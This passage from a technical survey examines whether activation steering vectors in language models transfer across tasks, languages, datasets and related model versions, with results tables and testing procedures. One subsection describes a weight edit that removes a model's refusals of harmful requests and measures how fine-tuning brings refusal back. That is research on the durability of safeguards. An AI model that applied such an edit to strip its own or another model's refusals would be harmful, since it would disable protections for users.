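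These results depend partly on how Yang and colleagues weighted the side effects, and all the single-layer methods had to use layer 20, which may not suit them all. But the results are consistent with AxBench's main finding and draw on many more measures of damage. Steering still has one clear advantage in their data, which is that the user can adjust its strength and get a stronger effect than the prompt produced, if the user accepts the side effects.

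Steering beat prompting in Braun and colleagues' small models, but this is a weaker exception than it first appears. Small models follow instructions poorly, and the properties tested, sentiment and topic, are broad ones that affect a whole text. Steering has much less to improve when a larger model is asked for a narrow concept.

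## Reusing a direction on other tasks, datasets and languages

Most tests so far used prompts much like the ones that produced the direction. A "reusable" direction could mean one that works on new examples from the same dataset, on another dataset for the same behavior, or on another task. A direction can easily work on new examples and still fail on a new task.

When a direction borrowed from one setting fails in another, it may not suit the new task, or steering may not work there with any direction. To distinguish these explanations, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also compute a native direction from the new setting's own data. If the native direction fails too, the borrowed direction's failure isn't evidence that it is unsuited to the task.

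### New examples and new wordings

A direction that works on average can still have the opposite of its intended effect on some new examples, even ones from the dataset it was computed from. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors computed with several different prompt styles performed about the same, so rewriting the training prompts probably won't fix the problem.

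Directions lose surprisingly little of their effect when the prompt is reworded. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, wrote eight prompt templates for each of twelve simple tasks, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =" for antonyms. Each template's direction was the mean difference between prompts with worked examples and prompts without them. Nadaf tested each direction on the other seven templates for its task, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

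In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the new wording lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points for plurals, antonyms and past tenses. The largest drop was 18 points, for translation from English to Spanish. These figures use the best layer and strength found for each case, so accuracy with fixed settings is likely to be somewhat lower.

Comparing directions can't replace testing them. After Nadaf controlled for task, the cosine similarity between two templates' directions explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. The model's unsteered accuracy on a task better predicted how well steering worked, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. That makes sense if these directions mostly bring out abilities the model already has.

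*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested a harder change, in which the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Behaviors that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to stay easy to steer with the new ones. Results were also similar for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so steerability seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the model.

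### The same behavior in another dataset

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues studied whether a model admits to using a hint. They took multiple-choice questions and added a cue, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. Their steering direction was the mean difference between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that didn't. They computed a separate direction on each of three question sets (MMLU, BBH and GPQA) and tested each direction on all three.

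Steering worked reliably only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models tested. Native directions, which come from the dataset they are tested on, raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Borrowed directions, which come from a different dataset, had about the same effect. Across the three models, a borrowed direction's effect on a dataset correlated at 0.97 with the native direction's effect there, but at only 0.22 with its own effect on the dataset it came from.

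The correlation of 0.97 is too high, because both effects were measured against the same unsteered answers, so noise in those answers affects both. When Nguyen, Cox and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlation was 0.75, though smaller samples also lower it. They also chose a different layer for each dataset, using probes that overfitted, so some of the differences between datasets may come from the choice of layer.

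A direction that has little effect on the dataset it was computed from may still be worth keeping, because it can work on another. In Qwen3.5 9B, directions from MMLU and BBH had almost no effect on those datasets but increased acknowledgment on GPQA.

### Transcribing speech from different sources

In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) found almost no loss when they reused a direction from one dataset on another. Their models take audio and text as input and can transcribe, summarize or translate a recording. To compute a transcription direction, they ran the same recordings with instructions to transcribe and with instructions for other tasks, then took the mean difference in activations at the last prompt token.

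One direction was computed from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, and another from Common Voice, using recordings in English, French, Arabic, Hindi and Russian. The table shows Qwen2-Audio's word error rates on LibriSpeech and character error rates on Common Voice. Rates can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. The random vector had the same length as the task vector.

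| Direction | LibriSpeech, no prompt | Common Voice, no prompt | LibriSpeech, with prompt | Common Voice, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239.9% | 159.7% | 4.18% | 28.6% |
| Random | 196.7% | 178.1% | 4.31% | 29.7% |
| From LibriSpeech | 8.31% | 38.5% | 3.75% | 25.6% |
| From Common Voice | 8.58% | 38.7% | 3.76% | 25.5% |

The way Baroudi and colleagues built the direction explains much of this success. Write the hidden state for recording $a$ and instruction $p$ as

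$$h(a,p) = r(a) + q(p) + c(a,p),$$

where $r$ depends only on the recording, $q$ only on the instruction, and $c$ on the combination. Both groups contain the same recordings, so $r$ cancels exactly. The instructions are also the same for both datasets, so the two directions can differ only through $c$. The experiment shows that $c$ matters little here, which nobody could have known beforehand. But it is an easier test than moving a direction between datasets with different instructions, and the layer and strength came from a search on recordings from both sources.

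When steered with the transcription direction and given no prompt, the model often kept writing after the recording ended, or wrote Russian and Arabic in Latin letters. In another model, Phi-4-Multimodal, a second direction for the alphabet, computed from text alone, lowered the character error rate for Russian from 91.4% to 62.2% but raised it slightly for Arabic, from 100.6% to 102.4%.

### Language vectors and the random baseline

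In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) tested reusing language vectors across datasets, languages and tasks. Each vector is the mean difference between question-and-answer texts in a given language and the same texts in English. Their prompts contain six worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. Adding the vector to the English examples worked best in most settings.

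The researchers divided each benchmark into separate parts for computing vectors, choosing settings and testing. For each language, they tried 96 combinations of layer, strength and token positions, and left the model unsteered if none helped on the validation questions. On MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems, this procedure raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over twelve languages from 61.01% to 65.87%.

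They then replaced each language's vector with another one of the same length and searched for settings in the same way:

| Vector | MGSM accuracy | Gain | Share of the own-language gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.01% | – | – |
| Own language | 65.87% | 4.86 | 100% |
| Nearest language | 63.59% | 2.58 | 53% |
| Random | 62.43% | 1.42 | 29% |
| Farthest language | 62.10% | 1.09 | 22% |

The nearest language's vector seems to recover half the gain from a language's own vector, but a random vector gives more than half as much as the nearest language's. Only the remaining 1.16 points, about 12 of 1,008 answers, could come from similarity between the languages. That difference is too small to be confident about, given that the 95% confidence interval for the own-language gain, over three repeated runs, was 3.0 to 7.8 points. Only the gain above a random vector should count as transfer, if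 "transfer" means that a vector carries something useful from one language to another.

Some pairs look much better than the average. Catalan's vector raised accuracy in Galician from 64.3% to 71.4%, compared with 73.8% for Galician's own vector and 65.5% for random ones. But "nearest" refers to the cosine between vectors, not linguistic family, and Basque's nearest neighbor was Swahili, whose vector lowered accuracy in Basque from 32.1% to 29.8%.

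The random baseline also weakens the evidence for transfer between datasets. Vectors and settings from MathOctopus, another multilingual math dataset, raised MGSM accuracy from 63.5% to 65.9% in nine languages, while native vectors reached 67.9%. Random vectors averaged 65.1% in the same languages. The comparison somewhat favors the random vectors because their settings came from MGSM itself, but it still gives little reason to credit the gain to the MathOctopus directions.

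Vectors computed from ordinary translated sentences did worse still, reaching only 62.0% on MGSM. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, they lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 58.9%. Vectors from single question-and-answer pairs reached 65.7% on MGSM, almost as high as the full method. The difference between English and another language inside the model apparently depends somewhat on whether the text is a question with an answer or an ordinary sentence.

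### From one task to another

Kirtane and Huang also applied language vectors from one task to another in Qwen 2.5 7B. MSVAMP is another set of arithmetic word problems. Each row averages over the languages the two datasets share.

| Vector from | Tested on | No steering | Native vector | Borrowed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | MGSM | 73.64% | 76.53% | 77.04% |
| MGSM | XNLI | 75.19% | 75.92% | 75.96% |
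| MSVAMP | MGSM | 71.69% | 74.34% | 72.22% |
| MGSM | MSVAMP | 75.18% | 76.68% | 75.18% |
| XNLI | MSVAMP | 76.05% | 77.63% | 75.83% |
| MSVAMP | XNLI | 75.19% | 75.92% | 74.04% |

The first row is the best result. The model got 433 of 588 math answers right without steering, 450 with native vectors and 453 with vectors from XNLI. The second row is less convincing, though it looks just as good, because a random vector gives nearly as much on XNLI. Over all fourteen XNLI languages, random vectors raised this model's accuracy by 0.51 points and native vectors by 0.70. Kirtane and Huang didn't test random vectors on MGSM in this model.

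Vectors transfer poorly between the two math datasets, yet vectors from a language-inference task help with math. This would be strange if the vectors carried mathematical skill. They share a shift in language, which may need a different strength in each task. In Llama, the best strength was 3 for every XNLI language and usually 0.5 for MSVAMP. The cross-task test reused settings chosen for native vectors, so retuning might fix some of the failures.

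Results for writing style are more mixed. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, computed directions for 36 traits from answers to short questions like "What makes a good cup of coffee?" and used them to steer summaries and emails. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and section headers weakened a lot in both models tested, while tweet style became stronger.

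These results don't show whether the problem lay in the directions or in the new tasks. Subbiah and colleagues didn't compute directions from summaries or emails for comparison, and they also switched to a different language model as judge, with a different scoring scale. They had chosen each strength using five short questions at a time, and a strength chosen that way may not suit a long email.

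### Why a format may travel better than a skill

The activation gradient suggests when a borrowed direction should work. Let $g_B$ be the average gradient of the loss on task B, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the directions computed from tasks A and B. For small pushes, the borrowed direction's share of the native direction's benefit is about

$$\frac{g_B\cdot v_A}{g_B\cdot v_B}.$$

Writing in capitals requires much the same change whether the model is answering a question about coffee or one about tax law. Capitalized tokens should become more probable in both cases, so $v_A$ and $v_B$ are likely to be similar in the ways that affect the output. Transcription is also something the model can already do, so the direction only has to select that task, while the words come from the recording.

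A reasoning skill requires a different next step in every problem, but averaging over right and wrong solutions removes most of what is specific to a problem. It leaves what the right solutions have in common, such as length, layout or a habit of checking. These shared features can help on another task if the model has the same bad habit there. For example, the anti-looping directions for Qwen3.5-0.8B raised scores on both math and instruction following, because endless repetition ruins answers on any task.

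This is only a tendency, as the style traits show. Before any transfer, formal tone and step-by-step structure, which affect a whole text, were easy to steer, while rhyme and screenplay format were hard. A format can also clash with the new task. If a model has learned to write impersonal summaries, for example, steering that works in casual answers may be too weak for summaries.

### Correctness in math and code

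In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) found that the same method of computing a "correctness" direction can produce one that helps in math and one that points the wrong way in code. They computed the direction as the mean difference between reference solutions and the model's own answers, added it while fine-tuning the model, and removed it after training. On GSM8K math problems, this raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 59.1% to 62.9%.

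On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the same method lowered that model's score from 47.0% to 45.8%. To find out why, Chen and colleagues computed a second direction for code by subtracting the model's own programs that failed their tests from those that passed. The cosine between the two code directions was −0.45 in this model and −0.44 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Steering towards the reference solutions therefore steered the model partly away from programs that pass.

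Reference solutions differ from a model's answers in style as well as correctness. All of the model's passing programs differed in syntax from the reference, so the reference programmers' style probably accounts for much of the code direction. The individual differences were also less consistent on code, where their average cosine with the mean direction was 0.48 on MBPP, compared with 0.81 on GSM8K.

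In the larger model, training with the pass-minus-fail direction gave 66.0%, compared with 65.2% for the reference direction and 64.8% for ordinary fine-tuning with neither. The improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is only about six problems out of 500, so the cosines are stronger evidence than the scores.

Chen and colleagues repeated their method on programming data rather than reusing the math direction for code. The assumption that "closer to the reference" means "more correct" did not hold there. They also used the direction in training, where it behaves differently than during generation. Adding the math direction during generation cut the fine-tuned model's GSM8K accuracy from 59.1% to 44.4%.

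A vector trained on math can also help with code. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) reports gains on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, in all four models tested. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, rose from 16.1% to 18.8%. A problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. However, these models had already been trained with the same steering method, so the result may not hold for an ordinary model. The paper also doesn't compare the math vector with a random vector or one trained on code, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the math data. Still, the gains make a general conflict between math and code unlikely.

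### Measuring transfer

The transfer ratio divides the gain from the borrowed direction by the gain from the native one. Let $s_0$ be the score on the new task without steering, $s_b$ the score with the borrowed direction, $s_n$ with the native direction, and $s_r$ the average with random directions. The ratio and its floor are

$$R=\frac{s_b-s_0}{s_n-s_0}, \qquad R_{\text{random}}=\frac{s_r-s_0}{s_n-s_0}.$$

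A ratio of 1 means the borrowed direction works as well as the native one. A ratio no higher than the floor means the borrowed direction's origin contributed nothing. For scores where lower is better, such as error rates, the numerator and denominator both change sign, so the ratio stays the same.

| Borrowed direction | Ratio | Random floor |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice to LibriSpeech, with prompt | 0.98 | −0.30 |
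| MathOctopus to MGSM, Llama | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Nearest language on MGSM, Llama | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| XNLI to MGSM, Qwen | 1.18 | not measured |
| MGSM to XNLI, Qwen | 1.05 | 0.73 (all XNLI languages) |

To measure the ratio for a new task:

1. Split the new task's data into parts for computing the native direction, choosing settings and final scoring. Keep translations or rewordings of one question in the same part.
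2. Compute the native direction with the same method and number of examples as the borrowed one.
3. Draw several random directions. Give all the directions the same side-effect limit and the same search over layers and strengths.
4. Score every direction on the same held-out prompts, along with the unsteered model.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions and recomputing the ratio each time.
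6. Run the borrowed direction once more with its original layer and strength. This shows what a user gets without any data from the new task.

If the native direction barely beats the random ones, the ratio is meaningless. MSVAMP's vectors have a ratio of −1.6 on XNLI, even though they lowered accuracy by only 1.15 points, because the native gain was just 0.73 points. In such cases it is better to report the scores themselves and look for a task on which steering works.

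## Reusing a direction in another version of the same model

An open-weight base model, trained only to predict text, usually has an instruction-tuned version that answers requests, often a version for mathematics, and further copies that other people fine-tune. Someone with a direction that works in one version can load it into another, and the program will accept it whenever the hidden states have the same number of entries. It gives no error message if the direction has lost its meaning in the new version.

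### Shared coordinates

A copied vector keeps its meaning only if the two models have the same width, depth and coordinates. The depths need to match so that "layer 20" is the same stage of the computation in both. Sharing coordinates means that each entry of the hidden state, such as entry 17, plays the same role in both models.

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the model's width and depth because it only changes the values of existing weights. It also tends to keep the same coordinates, because training starts from the old weights and moves them in small steps. Swapping two coordinates would require matching changes in every matrix that reads or writes them, and the completed swap wouldn't lower the loss.

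Two models trained from scratch have no such common starting point. Most current open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen, use RMSNorm, a normalization that divides the hidden state by its root mean square without first subtracting the mean. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that one can reorder the coordinates of such a model's hidden state, flip the sign of any of them, and adjust the weights to match without changing the outputs. A hidden state with $d$ coordinates allows $2^d\,d!$ such rearrangements, so coordinate 17 in one model can correspond to coordinate 203 in another, with the opposite sign.

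A steering direction has to follow the same relabeling. If the matrix $G$ reorders and flips the coordinates, then

$$G(h+\alpha v) = Gh + \alpha\,Gv ,$$

so the relabeled model needs $Gv$. Adding the old $v$ has the same effect as adding $G^{-1}v$ to the original model. For a random relabeling, the cosine between $v$ and $G^{-1}v$ averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. That is about 0.026 in a model with 1,536 dimensions, so the copied vector works no better than a random direction.

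Sweeney also compared real models and found that 96.2–100% of coordinates kept their positions among relatives of Qwen2.5 and of DeepSeek-R1-Distill. For Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which were pretrained separately, even the best reordering and sign flips predicted one model's hidden states worse than a constant average. Across the separately pretrained pairs tested, only 0.5–3.1% of coordinates matched the same coordinate in the other model across sets of prompts. Relabeling coordinates therefore can't make a direction reusable between these models, because they differ in more than the order and signs of their coordinates.

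Product names don't reliably show whether two models share coordinates. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 don't, despite their similar names. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B does share Qwen2.5's coordinates, although it carries another company's name. The model card, the description that accompanies a download, usually names the checkpoint from which training started.

A direction may not work in another version of a model even if the two versions share coordinates. Fine-tuning can change the activation gradient even if the coordinates stay the same, because the later layers respond differently.

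### Math vectors in base, instruct and math models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, swapped vectors among closely related models. They froze the model's weights and added a vector, initially zero, after every layer. The model wrote several answers to each math problem, and reinforcement learning adjusted the vectors to make answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely and those that scored below it less likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors contain about 100,000 numbers in total, and they raised the average score on six math benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%. Training all the model's weights instead gave 43.8%.

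Sinii and colleagues tested transfer by training vectors in the base, instruction-tuned and math versions of Qwen2.5 and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, then using each set in the other versions of the same model. The table shows the average accuracy in percent, with the transfer ratio in parentheses (1 for the model's own vectors).

| Model receiving the vectors | No vectors | Base vectors | Instruct vectors | Math vectors |
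|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B base | 0.5 | 22.7 (1) | 9.0 (0.38) | 7.6 (0.32) |
| Qwen 1.5B instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 (0.94) | 23.8 (1) | 16.6 (0.31) |
| Qwen 1.5B math | 11.3 | 19.5 (0.36) | 16.1 (0.21) | 34.1 (1) |
| Qwen 7B base | 12.0 | 36.4 (1) | 20.8 (0.36) | 30.0 (0.74) |
| Qwen 7B instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 (0.55) | 38.9 (1) | 34.8 (−0.34) |
| Qwen 7B math | 14.3 | 23.4 (0.32) | 15.8 (0.05) | 42.8 (1) |
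| Llama 8B base | 0.9 | 9.2 (1) | 3.2 (0.28) | – |
| Llama 8B instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 (0.74) | 21.8 (1) | – |

Vectors reused in another version of the same model helped in 13 of 14 cases, but they typically kept only about a third of their benefit (median ratio 0.34). Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and instruction tuning leave the useful directions "largely preserved", which seems too strong given that loss.

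The negative ratio reflects a small drop, since the math vectors lowered the 7B instruct model's score by only one point. The ratio is large in magnitude because the model's own vectors added just three points. On MATH-500, the score rose slightly with the math vectors, from 74.4% to 74.8%. The ratio of 0.05 is the bigger practical failure, because the 7B math model gained only 1.5 points from the instruct vectors, compared with 28.5 from its own.

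Vectors transferred better from base to instruct models than the other way round in all three families. One possible reason is that a base model's vectors have to produce an orderly, step-by-step answer as well as better math, while an instruct model already gives orderly answers without them. The scores are too noisy to compare individual ratios closely, though. The unsteered 7B base model's score has a reported spread of 5.85 points, and shifting it by up to that amount in either direction changes the ratio in its row from 0.36 to anything between 0.16 and 0.48.

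Some of the transferred gain may also come from opening words that suit every version of the model, which would have little to do with mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer mostly made answers begin with "To". Adding that word to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The transfer experiment did not include a similar prompt test or random vectors, so it does not rule out this explanation.

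The Llama results depend heavily on the chat template, the fixed text that a program wraps around a user's question. The two Llama rows in the table use the same template for both models. Sinii and colleagues also tested the instruct model with a different template, and it scored higher both without vectors (11.8%) and with its own (26.1%). With the base model's vectors it scored 11.7%, so the ratio fell from 0.74 to roughly zero. Vectors trained in the instruct model under that template raised the base model's score only from 0.91% to 0.95%.

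Both tests used the same vectors from the base model and the same instruct model weights, so mismatched coordinates between the two models can't explain the failure. The vectors must have depended on the wording around the question. Anyone who changes the template during an update should treat that change like a change of model, even if the weights stay the same.

Each vector also has to be applied at the layer it came from, because vectors at different layers achieve similar gains in different ways. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector applied at layer 10 caused a shift at layer 19 that had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 with the vector trained at that layer.

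### Reasoning and format directions

Zhuang and colleagues got good results with a single direction, the filtered one that reduces second-guessing. They computed it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and reused it unchanged in two other 1.5-billion-parameter models. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, with the unfiltered SEAL direction for comparison.

| Model | No steering | SEAL direction | Filtered direction |
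|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

The vector probably transfers because of the models' shared ancestry, more than the shared architecture and similar training data that Zhuang and colleagues suggest. NVIDIA made the Nemotron model, and the DeepScaleR team made theirs, by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with reinforcement learning. Both should have kept that model's coordinates, which a shared architecture alone wouldn't ensure.

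The three models also tend to write long answers with a lot of reflection, and the vector reduces both. Steering cut the average length of Nemotron's answers from 1,660 words to 1,147 and roughly halved the number of words associated with reflection. Shorter answers are more likely to finish within the token limit, so the gain could shrink with a higher limit.

These models have no transfer ratio because nobody computed directions in the models themselves for comparison. DeepScaleR gained 8.6 points, about half as much as the source model, but it started 12 points higher, which left less room to improve. A direction computed in DeepScaleR itself might have produced a larger gain or reached the same limit.

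A direction computed in a fine-tuned version of a model can steer the base model better than one computed in the base model itself. Stolfo and colleagues computed directions for format instructions, such as answering in JSON, in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The directions also worked in the base versions, both with and without the instruction in the prompt. In the 2B model, they worked better than the base model's own directions, giving a transfer ratio above 1. A direction for brevity from the tuned 9B model also shortened the base model's answers, and increasing its strength shortened them further.

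A likely reason is that the base model hardly reacts to instructions, so its hidden states with and without the request for JSON differ by little more than noise. The tuned model produces a clearer difference, and the direction computed from it can still steer the base model because that model was trained on plenty of JSON.

The math vectors transferred much less well from tuned to base models, with ratios of 0.28 to 0.38. The two experiments differ in the behavior, the model family and the method of finding the vectors, so they don't show which of these caused the gap. Format vectors may transfer better because the base model can already write in the format, whereas the math vectors have to improve long chains of reasoning.

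### Fine-tuning a model after steering it

One can also build the intervention into the weights and release the edited model, instead of adding a direction during generation. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested what happens when someone then fine-tunes that model for an ordinary purpose. They used five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and made two kinds of edit, one that suppressed refusals of harmful requests and one that made answers shorter.

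For a direction $d$ of length one and a matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden state, the refusal edit is

$$W' = W - a\,d\,d^\top W .$$

With $a=1$, the edit removes everything the matrix writes along $d$. The Llama models received this full edit, and the other two models received a weaker one that varied by layer. The brevity edit has a plus sign, so it strengthens whatever the matrix already writes along the brevity direction.

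Glass and colleagues then trained every weight of the edited models in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 question-and-answer examples, of which they estimate 0.1% were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewarded answers that a separate model scored highly. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused. The last column is a control in which the unedited model got the same supervised fine-tuning.

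| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Supervised training removed 69% of the edit's effect on average, although only about 260 of the training examples were refusals. SOLAR kept some of the effect, although it appears to have lost all of it if the control is ignored. In the control, the same training raised the unedited model's refusal rate to 0.79.

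The brevity edit lasted longer. After supervised training, the three Llama models' answers were as short as before or shorter, while SOLAR's returned to their original length and Qwen3 lost most of an effect that was small to begin with. Glass and colleagues think the brevity edit lasted longer because the training data contains direct examples of refusal but little that specifically rewards long answers. They don't report how supervised training changed the length of the unedited models' answers, so some of the Llama models' brevity may come from the training.

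Both edits survived RLHF almost completely. But the RLHF run used different data, fewer than half as many steps and a learning rate ten times lower, so this doesn't show that RLHF preserves edits better in general.

### How the behavior can return while the edit stays

Across all 20 runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, and 0.09% on average, so the return of the refusals can't be explained by training putting back what the edit had removed.

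Write $r = d^\top W$ for the row of numbers that determines how much the original matrix writes along $d$ for each of its inputs. The full edit sets this row to zero. Fine-tuning then adds a matrix $U$ to the weights, which creates a new row $s = d^\top U$. The fraction of the edit that training has reversed is

$$\frac{s\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}\,\cos(s,r).$$

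Both factors were small. In the supervised refusal runs, $s$ was about 2% as long as $r$. In the runs with the full edit, the cosine between $s$ and $r$ averaged 0.071. Training changed the matrices nearly three times as much along $d$ as along random directions, but the new row responds to different inputs from the old one.

Refusal can return without the old row if the model has another way to produce it. Suppose a model refuses whenever two signals add up to more than 1. The first signal travels along $d$ and equals 1, and the second takes another route and equals 0.5. The edit removes the first signal, so the total falls to 0.5 and the model complies. Fine-tuning on a few refusals then raises the second signal to 1.1, and the model refuses again even though the edit still keeps the first signal at 0.

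Glass and colleagues measured only the matrices they had edited in each layer and didn't trace the routes their models used, so the recovery could depend on other parts of attention. They expect that steering along the old direction again wouldn't restore the lost effect, but they didn't test this. They advise rerunning behavioral tests after any fine-tuning, because finding the edit in the weights proves very little about the model's behavior.

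A vector added only during generation is usually absent during fine-tuning, so training doesn't specifically push the model to counteract it. The vector can still stop working if fine-tuning changes how the later layers respond, but users can then recompute it in the new version. Glass and colleagues therefore prefer this kind of vector where users have access to activations.

### A checkpoint trained with the vector

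Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the vector switched on, which improved its results on GSM8K. Keeping the vector on during generation removed that gain, even though it matched the training conditions.

They suggest that the vector supplied the style and format of the reference solutions during training, so the weights could learn what makes a solution correct. Changes in the hidden states support part of this explanation. Training with the vector moved the hidden states almost at right angles to the vector (cosine about −0.05), while ordinary fine-tuning moved them partly along it.

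That explains why the weights didn't absorb the vector's shift, but not why adding the shift again does harm. The model processed correct reference solutions during training but has to continue its own text during generation, and a shift that suits the first may be too strong for the second. A team that used a direction in training shouldn't assume that it will also help in the finished product, and should first test the model with the steering strength set to zero.

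### What to do when a model is updated

The old direction is worth trying if the new version descends from the old one and has the same width and depth. (A quantized copy of the same weights also qualifies for a try.) The following steps show whether to keep it:

1. **Rerun the tests with the old settings.** Use the same held-out prompts as before, and run the new model without steering, with the old direction and with random directions. The unsteered run matters most, because the update may have added the behavior or removed it. Include the tests for side effects and harmful requests, and use the template that the new model will have in service.
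2. **Recompute the direction.** Run the original texts through the new model and use the same method, layer and token position. If the texts included the old model's own answers, generate new ones, since the new model may behave differently in the same places.
3. **Compare the old and new directions**, allowing for noise as described below.
4. **Choose the strength again for both directions.** Fine-tuning can change the length of the hidden states and the sensitivity of the later layers, so an unchanged strength may push too hard or too little. Search again under the same side-effect limit.
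5. **Compute the transfer ratio on held-out prompts**, with the recomputed direction as the native one. If the ratio is clearly below 1 and the difference matters in practice, switch to the recomputed direction. If neither direction beats the random ones, recheck the layer and the data before blaming the update.

The comparison in step 3 needs a baseline, because two noisy estimates of the same direction also differ. Split the texts into halves A and B and compute a direction from each half in each model. Under the noise assumptions used earlier for split halves, the cosine between the underlying directions is about

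$$\frac{\cos(v^A_{\text{old}},\,v^B_{\text{new}})}{\sqrt{\cos(v^A_{\text{old}},\,v^B_{\text{old}})\;\cos(v^A_{\text{new}},\,v^B_{\text{new}})}} .$$

If directions computed from the two halves of the texts have a cosine of 0.8 within each model and 0.72 across models, the corrected cosine is 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9, so the update hardly turned the direction. A cosine of 0.4 across models would give 0.5, a turn of 60 degrees. The two models should use different halves, because accidental features of shared texts would make the directions look more alike than they are.

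Overlapping data causes the same problem within one model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares directions computed from increasingly large sets of pairs with a reference direction computed from 500 pairs, on 36 datasets. This comparison is useful for seeing when more data stops helping. But if the smaller set's $n$ pairs are also among the 500, directions computed from pure noise already have a cosine of about $\sqrt{n/500}$, or 0.71 for 250 pairs.

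For trained vectors, cosine similarity is again not very informative. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), changing only the random seed produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other in the same model. A low cosine after an update may therefore not be caused by the update, so one has to compare the vectors' effects on the output.

Recomputing a mean difference takes so little work that it makes sense after every update, with the old direction serving as a check. Retraining vectors learned by reinforcement learning takes much more computation, since a single training step in the experiments of Sinii and colleagues used 2,048 generated answers. Computing the transfer ratio requires this retraining, so an easier first check is to compare the old vectors' gain in the new version with their gain in the old one. If the gain has barely changed, retraining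 can be postponed. If it has dropped, the new version may simply have less room to improve, as the 7B instruct model did. A short training run that starts from the old vectors would show whether further gains are possible.

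## Moving a direction to a model of another size or family

Researchers who report that a steering method works in both Llama and Qwen have usually used the same procedure to compute a new direction for each model. Kirtane and Huang, for example, computed one set of language vectors from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states and another from Qwen 2.5 7B's. Gains in both models show that the procedure is general, but finding out whether Llama's vectors would be useful in Qwen requires a separate test.

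A vector from Llama 3.1 8B can't be added directly to the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B, because Llama's hidden states have 4,096 entries and Qwen's have 3,584. Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states also have 4,096 entries, but equal width isn't enough, because separately pretrained models don't share coordinates.

Experiments on subliminal learning also give indirect evidence that a direction may not carry over to a model of another size. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait by training on another model's outputs, even though the outputs have no visible connection to the trait. In one experiment, a trait passed between copies of a single 7-billion-parameter model but not to models of other sizes. The evidence is indirect because the trait passes through training data, and nobody maps one model's activation space to the other's.

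### Fitting an activation map

An activation map does that translation. It is a function, usually linear, that predicts one model's hidden states from another's on the same texts. Moving a direction from a source model A to a target model B takes five steps:

1. Run both models on a few thousand neutral texts that have nothing to do with the behavior.
2. Match layers by relative depth, so that layer 16 of 32 goes with layer 20 of 40.
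3. Record both models' hidden states at the last token of each text.
4. Fit a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ so that $h_B \approx M h_A + b$.
5. Multiply the direction by $M$, scale the result to length one, and choose the strength again in the target.

Models from different families split text into tokens differently, so their tokens don't match one to one. Sadeghi and Becker therefore cut every text at a word boundary so that the last token ends at the same word in each model.

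They fit the map by ridge regression, which minimizes

$$\sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert M\rVert^2,$$

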